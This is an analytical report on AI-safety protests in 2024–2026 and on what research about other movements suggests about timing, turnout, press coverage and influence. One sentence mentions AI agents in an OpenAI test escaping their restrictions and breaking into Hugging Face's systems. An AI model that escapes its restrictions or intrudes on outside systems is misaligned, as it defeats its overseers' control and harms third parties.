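| 7–11 Feb 2025, 18 cities announced | Governments at Paris (timed) | Jones: about 20 in London | Westminster Extra | No known reply | Declaration with no new safety limits |
| 30 June 2025, London | Google DeepMind | Shu: about 60 | Business Insider | Minister expects companies to keep their promises | Google explains its testing in August, after a letter from politicians |
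| Feb 2026, online | Governments at New Delhi (timed) | PauseAI: petition and emails, no march | Nouvel Obs | One Australian assistant minister backs red lines | Summit focuses on access and infrastructure |
| 23 Feb 2026, Brussels | European Parliament | PauseAI: about 100 | None named | Several MEPs acknowledge the danger beforehand | No treaty talks |
| 28 Feb 2026, London | OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Google | Transformer: 300 at peak; Pull the Plug: 500 all day | Wall Street Journal, MIT Technology Review, Independent | No known reply | No known new promise |
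| 21 Mar 2026, San Francisco | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Campbell: dozens; Trazzi: nearly 200 | ABC7, Futurism | No direct reply | No known new promise |
| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Hindustan Times: over 200; Financial Express: about 400 | San Francisco Chronicle, Mission Local | No direct reply | Executives favour a slower pace in September; no link shown |
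| 15 Sept 2026, London | Downing Street | No count | Camden New Journal, IBTimes UK | Haigh promises to heed insiders' warnings | No known new law |
| 17 Sept 2026, San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | Torrez: about two dozen | KTVU, Africanews | No known reply | No known emergency declaration |
| 20 Oct 2026, about 50 American locations | Congress, before the midterms (timed) | KQED: about two dozen in San Francisco | Local television | No known reply | No vote on a freeze |
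| 14 Nov 2026, about 20 cities | Trump and Xi before their meeting (timed) | La Nación: about 150 in San Francisco; organisers: about 100 in Paris | La Nación, Uno TV | No known reply | No known effect on the talks |
| 21 Nov 2026, London | Downing Street | A News: hundreds; Подмосковье сегодня, citing TASS: about 1,000 | Anadolu, TASS | Burnham calls for global safeguards ten days later | No link shown |

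For most entries in the table, officials either said nothing or made statements they had other reasons to make. The exception is Google's disclosure in August 2025, which followed a letter and a reporter's questions.

### Three pairs of protests close in time

On 13 May 2024, PauseAI supporters protested outside a ministry in London and outside OpenAI in San Francisco. Both protests were part of the Seoul campaign, so they differed in target but not in timing. About 20 people came to the London protest and about a dozen to the one in San Francisco. London has more PauseAI members than any other city, according to Miller, which could easily explain the difference. Each protest led to one substantial article, though the GPT-4o launch probably helped the San Francisco protest get coverage.

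The protests in Parliament Square in February 2025 and at Google DeepMind that June are a better test of timing, because the same chapter organised both in the same city less than five months apart. The February protest, held before the Paris summit, drew about 20 people and an article in a local paper. The June protest drew about 60 people and an article in Business Insider. But PauseAI also held a conference in London that June, with about 60 volunteers. If only half of them joined the protest, the local turnout was about 30, not much larger than in February.

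The difference in coverage is harder to dismiss. At DeepMind the protesters made a specific accusation against a famous company, while in February they repeated a general demand for a treaty. But the accusation was based on the Seoul commitments, so the office protest also depended partly on a summit.

The demonstrations in Brussels and London in February 2026 were five days apart, and neither was tied to a decision. PauseAI (2026) held the Brussels demonstration on a Monday, at the end of its own training weekend. About 100 people came, many of them probably conference participants. London drew 300, but it had the movement's largest base, a Saturday date and a partner organisation, so the larger turnout is weak evidence of whether people would rather protest against companies or politicians.

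The London march also received far more press than the Brussels event. One reason may be that PauseAI could advertise it as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Campaigners had better access to politicians in Brussels. According to PauseAI, Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the European Parliament, told the conference there that the EU could still influence how the world governs AI. The London marchers had no comparable meeting with the executives they were addressing.

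### How much of the increase is growth?

Miller's estimate that attendance doubles about every seven months offers a way to compare London protests from different years. About 20 people protested there on 13 May 2024, and the King's Cross march took place 21.5 months later. At Miller's rate, the expected turnout was

20 × 2^(21.5/7) ≈ 168.

Growth alone would therefore have added 148 people, just over half of the actual increase of 280. The choice of offices can explain at most the remaining 132.

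The same calculation for the other London protests with known turnout gives these results:

| London protest | Target | Expected from growth | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Ministry | 20 (starting point) | 20 |
| 9 Feb 2025 | Parliament Square | 48 | 20 |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind | 77 | 60 |
| 28 Feb 2026 | Four company offices | 168 | 300 |
| 21 Nov 2026 | Downing Street | 401 | "Hundreds" to 1,000 |

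Turnout does not consistently exceed predictions at company offices or fall short of them at government sites. The DeepMind protest was smaller than expected even though conference volunteers were in town. The November march on Downing Street may have drawn more than twice the expected number, if TASS counted correctly.

The estimate is partly circular, however. Miller published it in June 2026, after the February march, and its growth rate is based partly on the 300 marchers it is used here to explain. A fairer test uses only the earlier protests. An increase from 20 people in May 2024 to 60 in June 2025 implies a doubling time of about 8.6 months, which predicts about 114 people for February 2026. That is close to PauseAI's own forecast of "over 100", published the same week. On this calculation, something other than growth brought in nearly 190 of the marchers.

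Both calculations depend heavily on the starting point. Turnout did not grow between May 2024 and February 2025, then tripled in less than five months. Foot reports that two people attended the British group's first protest, outside DeepMind in 2023. Starting from that protest gives a doubling time of about 4.6 months instead of seven.

Extending the curve forward is even less reliable. Miller imagines a future march of a million people in Westminster, but if the crowd kept doubling every seven months from 300, it would not reach that size until the end of 2032. A reader of his post made a similar calculation for his hope of 10,000 dedicated volunteers and got about six years. Miller expects an AI catastrophe to bring people in much faster, so he is not relying on the curve alone.

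### Partners, weekdays and frightening news

The King's Cross march drew more people than growth alone would predict, and Pull the Plug probably accounts for most of the difference. Miller says that Pull the Plug and PauseAI were represented in equal numbers, which would put PauseAI's share at about 150. That is slightly below the 168 that his growth rate predicts and somewhat above the 114 from the earlier protests. Either comparison leaves few extra marchers who might have come because the target was a company office. The target may still have raised turnout indirectly by attracting Pull the Plug, which campaigns about AI's existing harms and so has more reason to march on Google than to ask ministers for a treaty on superintelligence.

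Marching together in February drew a larger crowd but made the message less specific, because Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops, whereas PauseAI wants an international pause. By the autumn the two groups were planning separate marches. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* announced one for 5 December, also starting at the BBC, and invited people to join climate, anti-racist, trade union and other blocs. The reports of PauseAI UK's November march do not mention Pull the Plug as an organiser. If PauseAI drew several hundred people without Pull the Plug, its own following had grown faster than a comparison with the combined February crowd suggests.

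The day of the week seems to have mattered at least as much in San Francisco. Stop The AI Race drew up to 200 people on a Saturday in March and between 200 and 400 on a Saturday in July, but only about two dozen on a Thursday morning in September. The October walkout, on a Tuesday, drew about the same number to OpenAI's headquarters. The company, the city and many of the activists were the same, so the choice of target cannot account for a tenfold difference. The September organisers had also given people only a few days' notice. Weekend protests can be small too, as the 20 people in Parliament Square in February 2025 had gathered on a Sunday.

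News about AI is another possible cause of growth. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yeni Şafak reported the incident as background to the November march in London. The incident cannot explain the large march in San Francisco on 11 July, because Hugging Face did not disclose the attack until 16 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. It may explain part of the increase in London that autumn, together with the researchers' warnings.

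People who are alarmed about AI do not always protest. If at least 20,000 people joined PauseAI UK's campaign in September, even a crowd of 1,000 in November would be at most one in twenty of them. Many AI researchers live in San Francisco, but the September march there drew only two dozen people, even though it took place in the same week as the surge in Britain.

### One large crowd or many small ones

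Timed protests tend to be spread over many cities, while the office marches brought everyone to one place, so comparing their largest crowds is misleading. Comparing London's 20 protesters with the 300 at King's Cross understates how many people the Seoul protests mobilised, even if their total fell well short of the upper estimate of 280.

Many small protests and a single large march also attract different coverage. Small protests led to one story about a worldwide movement in May 2024 and to many local television reports in October 2026. A single large march suits a national newspaper better because it provides an impressive photograph and a claim to a record. Campaigners who want to put pressure on many governments have a reason to accept smaller crowds, because a minister in Ottawa learns nothing about her own voters from a march in London.

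San Francisco offers the closest comparison between timed and untimed protests, because Stop The AI Race held Saturday events there in March, July and November 2026, all at or past OpenAI's headquarters. Only the November rally was timed to a political meeting, between Trump and Xi. It drew about 150 people, fewer than the July march by every count and no more than Trazzi claimed for March, although AI had been in the news all autumn. The November protest reached about twenty cities, so the date seems to have done more to spread the protest than to increase turnout in San Francisco, where the group was already strongest.

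## What research on other movements says about timing

Research on other movements suggests that timing a protest to a political decision can help it get into the news, mainly when the protest is about that decision. Timing helps less if the decision itself makes a lot of news. There is less evidence that a well-chosen date changes what politicians do. Protest seems to affect what legislators discuss more than how they vote, and none of the best-known studies compares similar protests held on and off the date of a decision. Most of this research also concerns familiar causes, such as peace or civil rights, and crowds much larger than the 20 to 300 people at a typical AI protest.

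### Legislatures attract reporters and compete for them

The most useful evidence on small protests comes from Madison, Wisconsin, a state capital of about 200,000 people. In *Political Processes and Local Newspaper Coverage of Protest Events*, Oliver and Maney (2000) used police records to list 541 public events and displays from 1993 to 1996 that were meant to influence other people. Of these, 242 were rallies, marches, vigils or protests without a permit. The researchers then searched the city's two daily newspapers for any mention of each one. Because the police records included protests that reporters ignored, they could calculate the share of protests that got into the papers, which was 46%.

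Protests about bills and other legislative business got the most coverage. But protests on every kind of subject got less coverage while the legislature was in session:

| Subject of the protest | Covered, legislature in session | Covered, legislature not in session |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative issue | 67% | 80% |
| Other conflict | 35% | 46% |
| No conflict | 20% | 33% |

After adjusting for crowd size and other factors, Oliver and Maney estimate that a legislative session multiplied a protest's odds of coverage by e^(−1.06), or about 0.35. That would lower a 50% chance of coverage to about 26%. A protest about a bill during a session was still much more likely to be covered than a protest about some other conflict outside one, so being about a bill raised the chance of coverage more than competition during the session lowered it. Unlike protests, ceremonies and speeches got more coverage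 during sessions.

Crowd size mattered a great deal within the range of most AI protests:

| Estimated crowd | Protests | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 22 | 18% |
| 6–15 | 39 | 21% |
| 16–30 | 56 | 39% |
| 31–99 | 80 | 58% |
| 100–499 | 36 | 64% |
| 500 or more | 9 | 100% |

Coverage rose from 39% to 64% as protest size increased from 20 people to 300. The gap in coverage between legislative and other conflicts was larger, at more than 30 percentage points. A group that cannot draw a bigger crowd may be able to make up for it by protesting about a bill that reporters are already following. PauseAI gave up this advantage in Brussels in February 2026 by leaving the pending amendment to the AI Act out of its demands.

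Oliver and Maney also have some evidence on protesting at someone else's event, as PauseAI did at the Bletchley gate. Newspapers covered 60% of unpermitted protests at speeches and hearings, 40% of those that stood alone, and 33% of those at social or entertainment events. This fits the idea that reporters cover a protest when they are already there for political news. However, only 15 protests took place at speeches or hearings, and if newspapers had covered three fewer of them, the rate would have been the same as for protests that stood alone.

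Elections may reduce news coverage of small protests. The number of protests in Madison rose from 68 in 1995 to 77 in 1996, a presidential election year, but the share that got coverage fell from 62% to 35%. Protests of 100 or more people kept their coverage, so the drop was among smaller ones. Oliver and Maney suspect the election caused it but warn that two years are too few to be sure. An election does not always have this effect, since Irreplaceable's walkout two weeks before the 2026 midterms still got a good deal of local television coverage.

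The researchers also found that protests got less coverage when many other public events took place within about two weeks before or after them, as is normal around an international summit. Protests whose organisers came from outside the city also got less coverage, after adjustment for other factors, though there were only 15 of these. PauseAI's international crowd in Brussels would have had this disadvantage.

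The study is limited because the researchers had to estimate most crowd sizes themselves. They counted whole periods as "in session", including Mondays and weekends when legislators did not meet, so their results concern the legislative season, not the day of a vote. They also counted a passing mention as coverage. Wouters (2013) criticises that approach in *From street to screen* because some demonstrations get detailed reports and others very little. He studied television news, which he argues has a far greater reach than newspapers.

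### Washington's unreported demonstrations

Small protests have a harder time getting news coverage in a national capital, where they compete with many others. In *Images of protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in two leading newspapers and on three national television networks. The records contained 1,209 demonstrations for 1982 and 1,856 for 1991. More than half had fewer than 25 participants, and most got no coverage in these outlets.

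Large demonstrations did better at getting coverage, as did those on a subject already in the news, such as the Gulf War in 1991. Researchers call the rise and fall of interest in a subject an "issue attention cycle". The Communication Initiative's summary of later work on the same Washington protests lists this cycle among the strongest predictors of coverage.

AI groups may therefore gain more by protesting when AI is in the news than when politicians are meeting. In May 2023, a small protest at University College London got wide coverage because Sam Altman was speaking there, a day after he had met the prime minister, although no government decision was due. A summit offers the same opportunity only if reporters come to write about the danger that worries the protesters. Reporters did so more at the Bletchley summit than at the one in New Delhi.

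A protest can get coverage without readers learning what the protesters want. Smith, McCarthy and colleagues (2001), in *From Protest to Agenda-Building*, examined how newspapers and television described the Washington protests they covered. They concluded that organisers could attract reporters and still get stories that undermined their message. AI protesters have mostly fared better, since the known reports of their protests usually include the demand for a pause. It may help that the subject is unfamiliar, because reporters have to explain why anyone would protest against AI before describing the crowd.

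### Hearings are easier to win than votes

Early research on political influence assumed that whatever helps a movement mobilise people also helps it change policy. According to a review of the field by Amenta (2010), scholars first looked for the causes of influence in a movement's resources, its organisation and the way it presented its cause. Later work paid more attention to the political conditions that allow a movement to have an effect. A well-attended, well-reported march may change nothing if the people in power have other reasons to refuse its demands.

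The Vietnam War is a good case to study because Congress voted on it repeatedly while people protested. McAdam and Su's *The War at Home* compares protests reported in The New York Times from 1965 to 1973 with votes in Congress over time. It tests three explanations of how protest might work. Disruption might force legislators to give way. Large, moderate demonstrations might show them what many voters want, while extreme ones would put them off. Or protest might work indirectly, by changing public opinion.

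The results, which McAdam and Su call mixed, did not fit any of these explanations well. Protests with violence or property damage were associated with more votes for peace but slower action by Congress. Large demonstrations were associated with more frequent votes on the war but a lower chance of a pro-peace result. Organisers may have held their largest marches when Congress was least sympathetic, in which case the marches did not cause the unfavourable votes.

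This evidence is a poor guide to AI protests. The war was killing Americans and voters knew about it, while few people have firm views on training limits for AI models. McAdam and Su's data would also have missed most protests of 20 people, because it covered only those reported in a national newspaper. At most, AI protesters can learn from it that a movement can get a vote and still lose it. The Sanders–Casar bill would probably lose if Congress voted on it tomorrow.

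Other researchers have found that movements have more influence early in the legislative process. King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005), in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, studied American state legislatures that considered giving women the vote. Suffragists got legislators to take up the issue, but differences in their tactics and organisation mattered less once a bill reached a vote. The researchers attribute this to each stage having stricter rules and greater consequences than the one before. A legislator risks little by introducing a bill to please campaigners, but a vote that could make it law is riskier.

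Soule and King (2006) applied the same reasoning to the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have added equality of the sexes to the US Constitution. They also found that movement organisations mattered more at the earlier stages. The amendment passed Congress in 1972 but fell three states short of ratification. Supporters held all-night vigils around a June 1982 vote in the Illinois Senate, one of the last chances for ratification, but they lost the vote.

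Olzak and Soule similarly found in 2009 that environmental protest led to more congressional hearings on the environment but not to more laws, according to Ring-Ramirez and Earl's *Spillover Through Shared Agendas*. Campaigners who protest only at the final vote may therefore miss the stage where protest works best. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) complained that researchers had looked almost exclusively at the passage of laws, which leaves out protests that led to a hearing.

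Later research by Soule, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, qualifies this conclusion. It found that movement organisations had more influence than other interest groups at the later stages of policymaking, because legislators drafting a bill wanted their expertise, for example on which species most needed protection. The two findings are compatible, since a movement may have less influence late in the process than at the start and still have more than other interest groups. Because the later influence came from expert advice, the finding supports Encode's work on SB 53 more than it supports a rally on the day of the vote.

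Lobbying also makes a protest's effect harder to measure, because companies and interest groups approach the same legislators at the same time. Strickland's 2025 study of the Equal Rights Amendment, described in ICPSR's *A unique look at why the Equal Rights Amendment failed*, combined 6,952 votes by state legislators with lobbyists' registrations from 374 legislative sessions. Nobody has comparable data on AI legislation. Without it, a researcher who found that a bill failed after a protest could not tell whether the protest had no effect or the other side lobbied harder.

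The finding about early stages probably applies to small groups, since introducing a bill or asking a question in Parliament requires only one willing politician. It also suggests that the best time to protest is often before a summit or vote has a public date. PauseAI's petition about the Paris summit asked for a place on the agenda, the kind of request movements have had most success with, but it probably came too late.

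### Rain on Tax Day

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing American tax returns, supporters of the conservative Tea Party movement rallied across the United States. In the congressional elections of November 2010, Republicans did well in many places that had held large rallies. That alone is weak evidence that the rallies won votes, because a place with many angry conservatives will have both larger rallies and more Republican votes. In describing this problem to The Harvard Crimson (2013), David Yanagizawa-Drott, one of four economists who studied the rallies, said that protests might merely reflect changes in people's policy preferences.

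The economists, Madestam and three colleagues (2013), used rain to separate these explanations. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Some people stay at home when it rains, so rallies in wet places are smaller.
2. Whether it rains on one particular day is close to a matter of luck, as long as the comparison is between places with a similar usual chance of rain in April.
3. Wet and dry places should therefore be alike, on average, in how conservative they were before the rallies.
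4. Rain in April 2009 should not affect anyone's vote in November 2010 except through the size of the rally. If dry places later vote more Republican, the larger rallies are the likely cause.

In its simplest form, the estimate is a ratio:

votes gained per protester = (Republican votes in dry places − Republican votes in wet places) ÷ (protesters in dry places − protesters in wet places)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that dry counties averaged 1,000 protesters and 50,000 Republican votes, while otherwise similar wet counties averaged 600 protesters and 46,000 votes. The extra 400 protesters would then account for 4,000 votes, or ten each.

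Each additional protester produced an estimated 7 to 14 votes, according to The Week's *Here's how you can tell if a protest is working*. The Harvard Crimson reports that between 440,000 and 810,000 protesters produced 3.2 to 5.8 million additional Republican votes. It describes the protester figures as growth in attendance, but they make more sense as low and high estimates of total attendance, since both then give about seven votes per protester. Elected officials also voted more conservatively where rallies had been larger.

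A rally could affect far more votes than it had participants because it strengthened the local movement. Larger rallies led to more donations, media coverage, activity on social networks and later events. The protest thus had its main effect over the following year and a half, on the people who took part and those they recruited.

Every rally in the study took place on Tax Day, so the economists could compare large rallies with small ones but could not test whether Tax Day was a better date than an ordinary Saturday. The shared date may have helped organisers draw crowds in many towns at once, as a shared date helped PauseAI before the Seoul summit, but differences in rainfall can't be used to test that.

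Critics have also questioned rain as a method. Jonathan Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2024) lists nearly 200 things that researchers have linked to the weather. Any of them could let rain affect an outcome without going through the cause under study, which would break the fourth step. For example, a wet day may keep people away from other gatherings or change their mood. The long gap before the election makes many of these routes unlikely in the Tea Party study, but not impossible.

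If the estimate applied directly, the two dozen people at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 would have added about 170 to 340 votes. That figure is not credible, because the Tea Party's supporters had a major party to vote for, whereas neither American party campaigned on pausing AI. PauseAI's early London crowds were also small and consisted mostly of committed members, who may come whatever the weather and who already know one another. The mechanism is more likely than the number to apply to AI protests. If it does, organisers should judge a protest by how many newcomers are still active a year later, and choose a date when newcomers can come.

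### Whose mind does a protest change?

Politicians may also respond directly to what they see of a protest. Wouters and Walgrave tested this in *Demonstrating Power* (2017) by showing Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports about a demonstration. The reports varied in the size of the crowd, how much the protesters agreed with each other, and how respectable and committed they appeared. Each politician was randomly assigned a version, so differences in their answers could be attributed to the reports.

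Crowd size and agreement among the protesters had the strongest effects. Politicians who saw large, united crowds considered the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more willing to act on it. The experiment measured politicians' stated opinions and intentions, not their later votes. It also dealt only with protests that had already made the television news, and getting that coverage is the hardest part for a group of 20.

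These results suggest that AI groups face a trade-off between size and unity when they protest together. When PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug in February 2026, a politician watching the news would have seen a larger but less united crowd than PauseAI could have drawn alone. The experiment did not vary the date of the demonstration, so it cannot show whether politicians pay more attention just before a vote.

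Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that nonviolent ones drove news coverage, speeches in Congress and public opinion on civil rights, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters were violent, attention moved to crime and disorder. This supports PauseAI's rule that its protests stay peaceful and lawful. But much of the attention to civil rights came from attacks on protesters, whereas police at AI marches have mostly just closed the street.

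Protests may also affect elections through voters who did not attend. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Protests Can Swing Elections* describes a study by Gillion and Soule of every congressional election from 1960 to 1990. They scored local protests by political leaning and by how much notice they were likely to attract, such as by drawing a large crowd. About 90% of the protests in the 1960s and 1970s were on the left, and voters and candidates could tell which party those protests favoured. A call to pause AI does not clearly favour any party, which helps PauseAI gather signatures from many parties but makes it harder to punish anyone at the polls.

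*Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) is the strongest recent challenge to the idea that protest works. Gethin and Pons examined 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022, using internet searches, Twitter posts and frequent opinion surveys. The protests prompted a lot of online activity but had almost no measurable effect on political attitudes or votes. The one exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020.

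Most of these movements were far larger than any AI protest, so a march of 300 is unlikely to change national opinion by itself. The researchers' methods could still miss an effect on a single minister or a few hundred recruits. The subject may also matter, because Americans already had settled views on guns and immigration, whereas many people have heard little about the risks of advanced AI and could be easier to persuade. Nobody has tested this with an AI protest.

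### Large crowds at summits

The closest precedent for protests at the AI summits is the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. Governments had promised to agree there on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions. Tens of thousands of people marched through the city halfway through the talks, and police detained nearly 1,000 of them. The conference ended without a binding treaty, and governments only "took note" of a short accord that a smaller group of leaders had negotiated in the final hours.

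Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer, in *Media attention for climate change around the world* (2013), compared newspapers in 27 countries and found that coverage of climate change tended to peak around the UN conferences. That did not necessarily mean more coverage of the protesters. The thousands of reporters in Copenhagen also had presidents, leaked drafts and collapsing negotiations to write about. A march of tens of thousands was still hard to ignore, but a protest of twenty people would have faced the same competition for coverage without the size to attract attention.

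Campaigners in Copenhagen also disagreed about how to use the summit. Jennifer Hadden's *Networks in Contention* (2015) maps the links between the organisations involved. One group lobbied delegates inside the conference, while another demanded "climate justice" and preferred protest and civil disobedience. Organisations tended to choose the tactics of those they worked with, which reinforced the split. The AI movement is much smaller but has similar divisions.

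Protests outside a summit can also make lobbying inside harder. Dana Fisher's *COP-15 in Copenhagen* (2010) argued that the large protests outside contributed to the organisers' decision to restrict access for civil society groups, many of them officially accredited. By the last days, only a few hundred of their representatives could enter. PauseAI's small, orderly protests are unlikely to provoke such a reaction, and the group had no access to lose at Bletchley. It would have more to lose at a meeting like its 2026 conference in the European Parliament.

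Protesters had a more direct effect on the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle, where blockades delayed the opening. The talks then collapsed, though governments were also deeply divided over trade in farm products and labour standards. Blocking a summit takes thousands of people, so a group of 300 could not expect the same effect, even if it were willing to break the law. Almeida and Lichbach (2003) compared activists' own internet reports of the Seattle campaign with four conventional media sources, because relying on any one source can distort the record. The same problem affects the AI protests, many of which are known only from PauseAI's announcements.

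A large nuclear freeze rally in Central Park coincided with a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament, but the session ended in July 1982 without agreement on a disarmament programme. The freeze campaign had more success in domestic politics. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, after the campaign had won local ballots.

The campaign's breadth probably helped it more than timing its rally to the UN's calendar did. Lovely describes a coalition that included retired admirals, labour unions and advocates of a balanced budget, and cites the historian Henry Maar's view that religious groups were its most important backers. These groups could reach members of Congress in their districts after the rally. The AI protests timed to summits have lacked a crowd of that size and a similar network of supporting groups.

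### How Europe turned against genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops offer the most encouraging precedent for small AI safety groups. They opposed a new and profitable technology backed by powerful companies, before any disaster had shown it to be dangerous. Some of their protests were small stunts. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied the headquarters of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, and others took off their clothes at the 1996 World Food Summit in Rome. The summit protest attracted considerable attention, though surely more because of the nudity than the timing.

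Opposition to GM food grew between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several European governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which began an EU-wide halt on approvals that lasted several years. By 2018, European farmers grew GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

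Campaigners against GM food in Europe did not choose the dates that mattered most. In March 1996 the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease had probably infected people, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. GM crops began arriving in Europe at about the same time, and in February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. These events made the public more receptive to warnings about GM food, although none of them showed that it was unsafe. Environmental groups had a campaign ready.

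A small AI group could prepare for such moments too. Sign-ups to PauseAI's British campaign surged in September 2026 after alarming news about AI, and no summit had produced a comparable response. But organizers can't book a square or brief volunteers months ahead of an unexpected event. San Francisco's September march, for example, was arranged hastily and drew two dozen people.

The GM victory would be hard to repeat for two reasons. The campaigners had allies in government, including Green parties in several countries, and a single European country could ban a crop within its borders on its own. A national pause on frontier AI would not bind companies abroad. The United States comes closest to being able to act alone, because many leading developers and chip designers are American.

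The other difference is that shoppers had little reason to defend GM food. It was slightly cheaper to produce but offered them no obvious benefit, and supermarkets could replace it with ordinary soya or maize. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, and many like them. Under PauseAI's proposal they would lose only possible future improvements, which is easier to accept than a ban. But supermarkets could advertise that they had dropped GM ingredients, and no AI company has yet found a similar reason to advertise that it has paused development.
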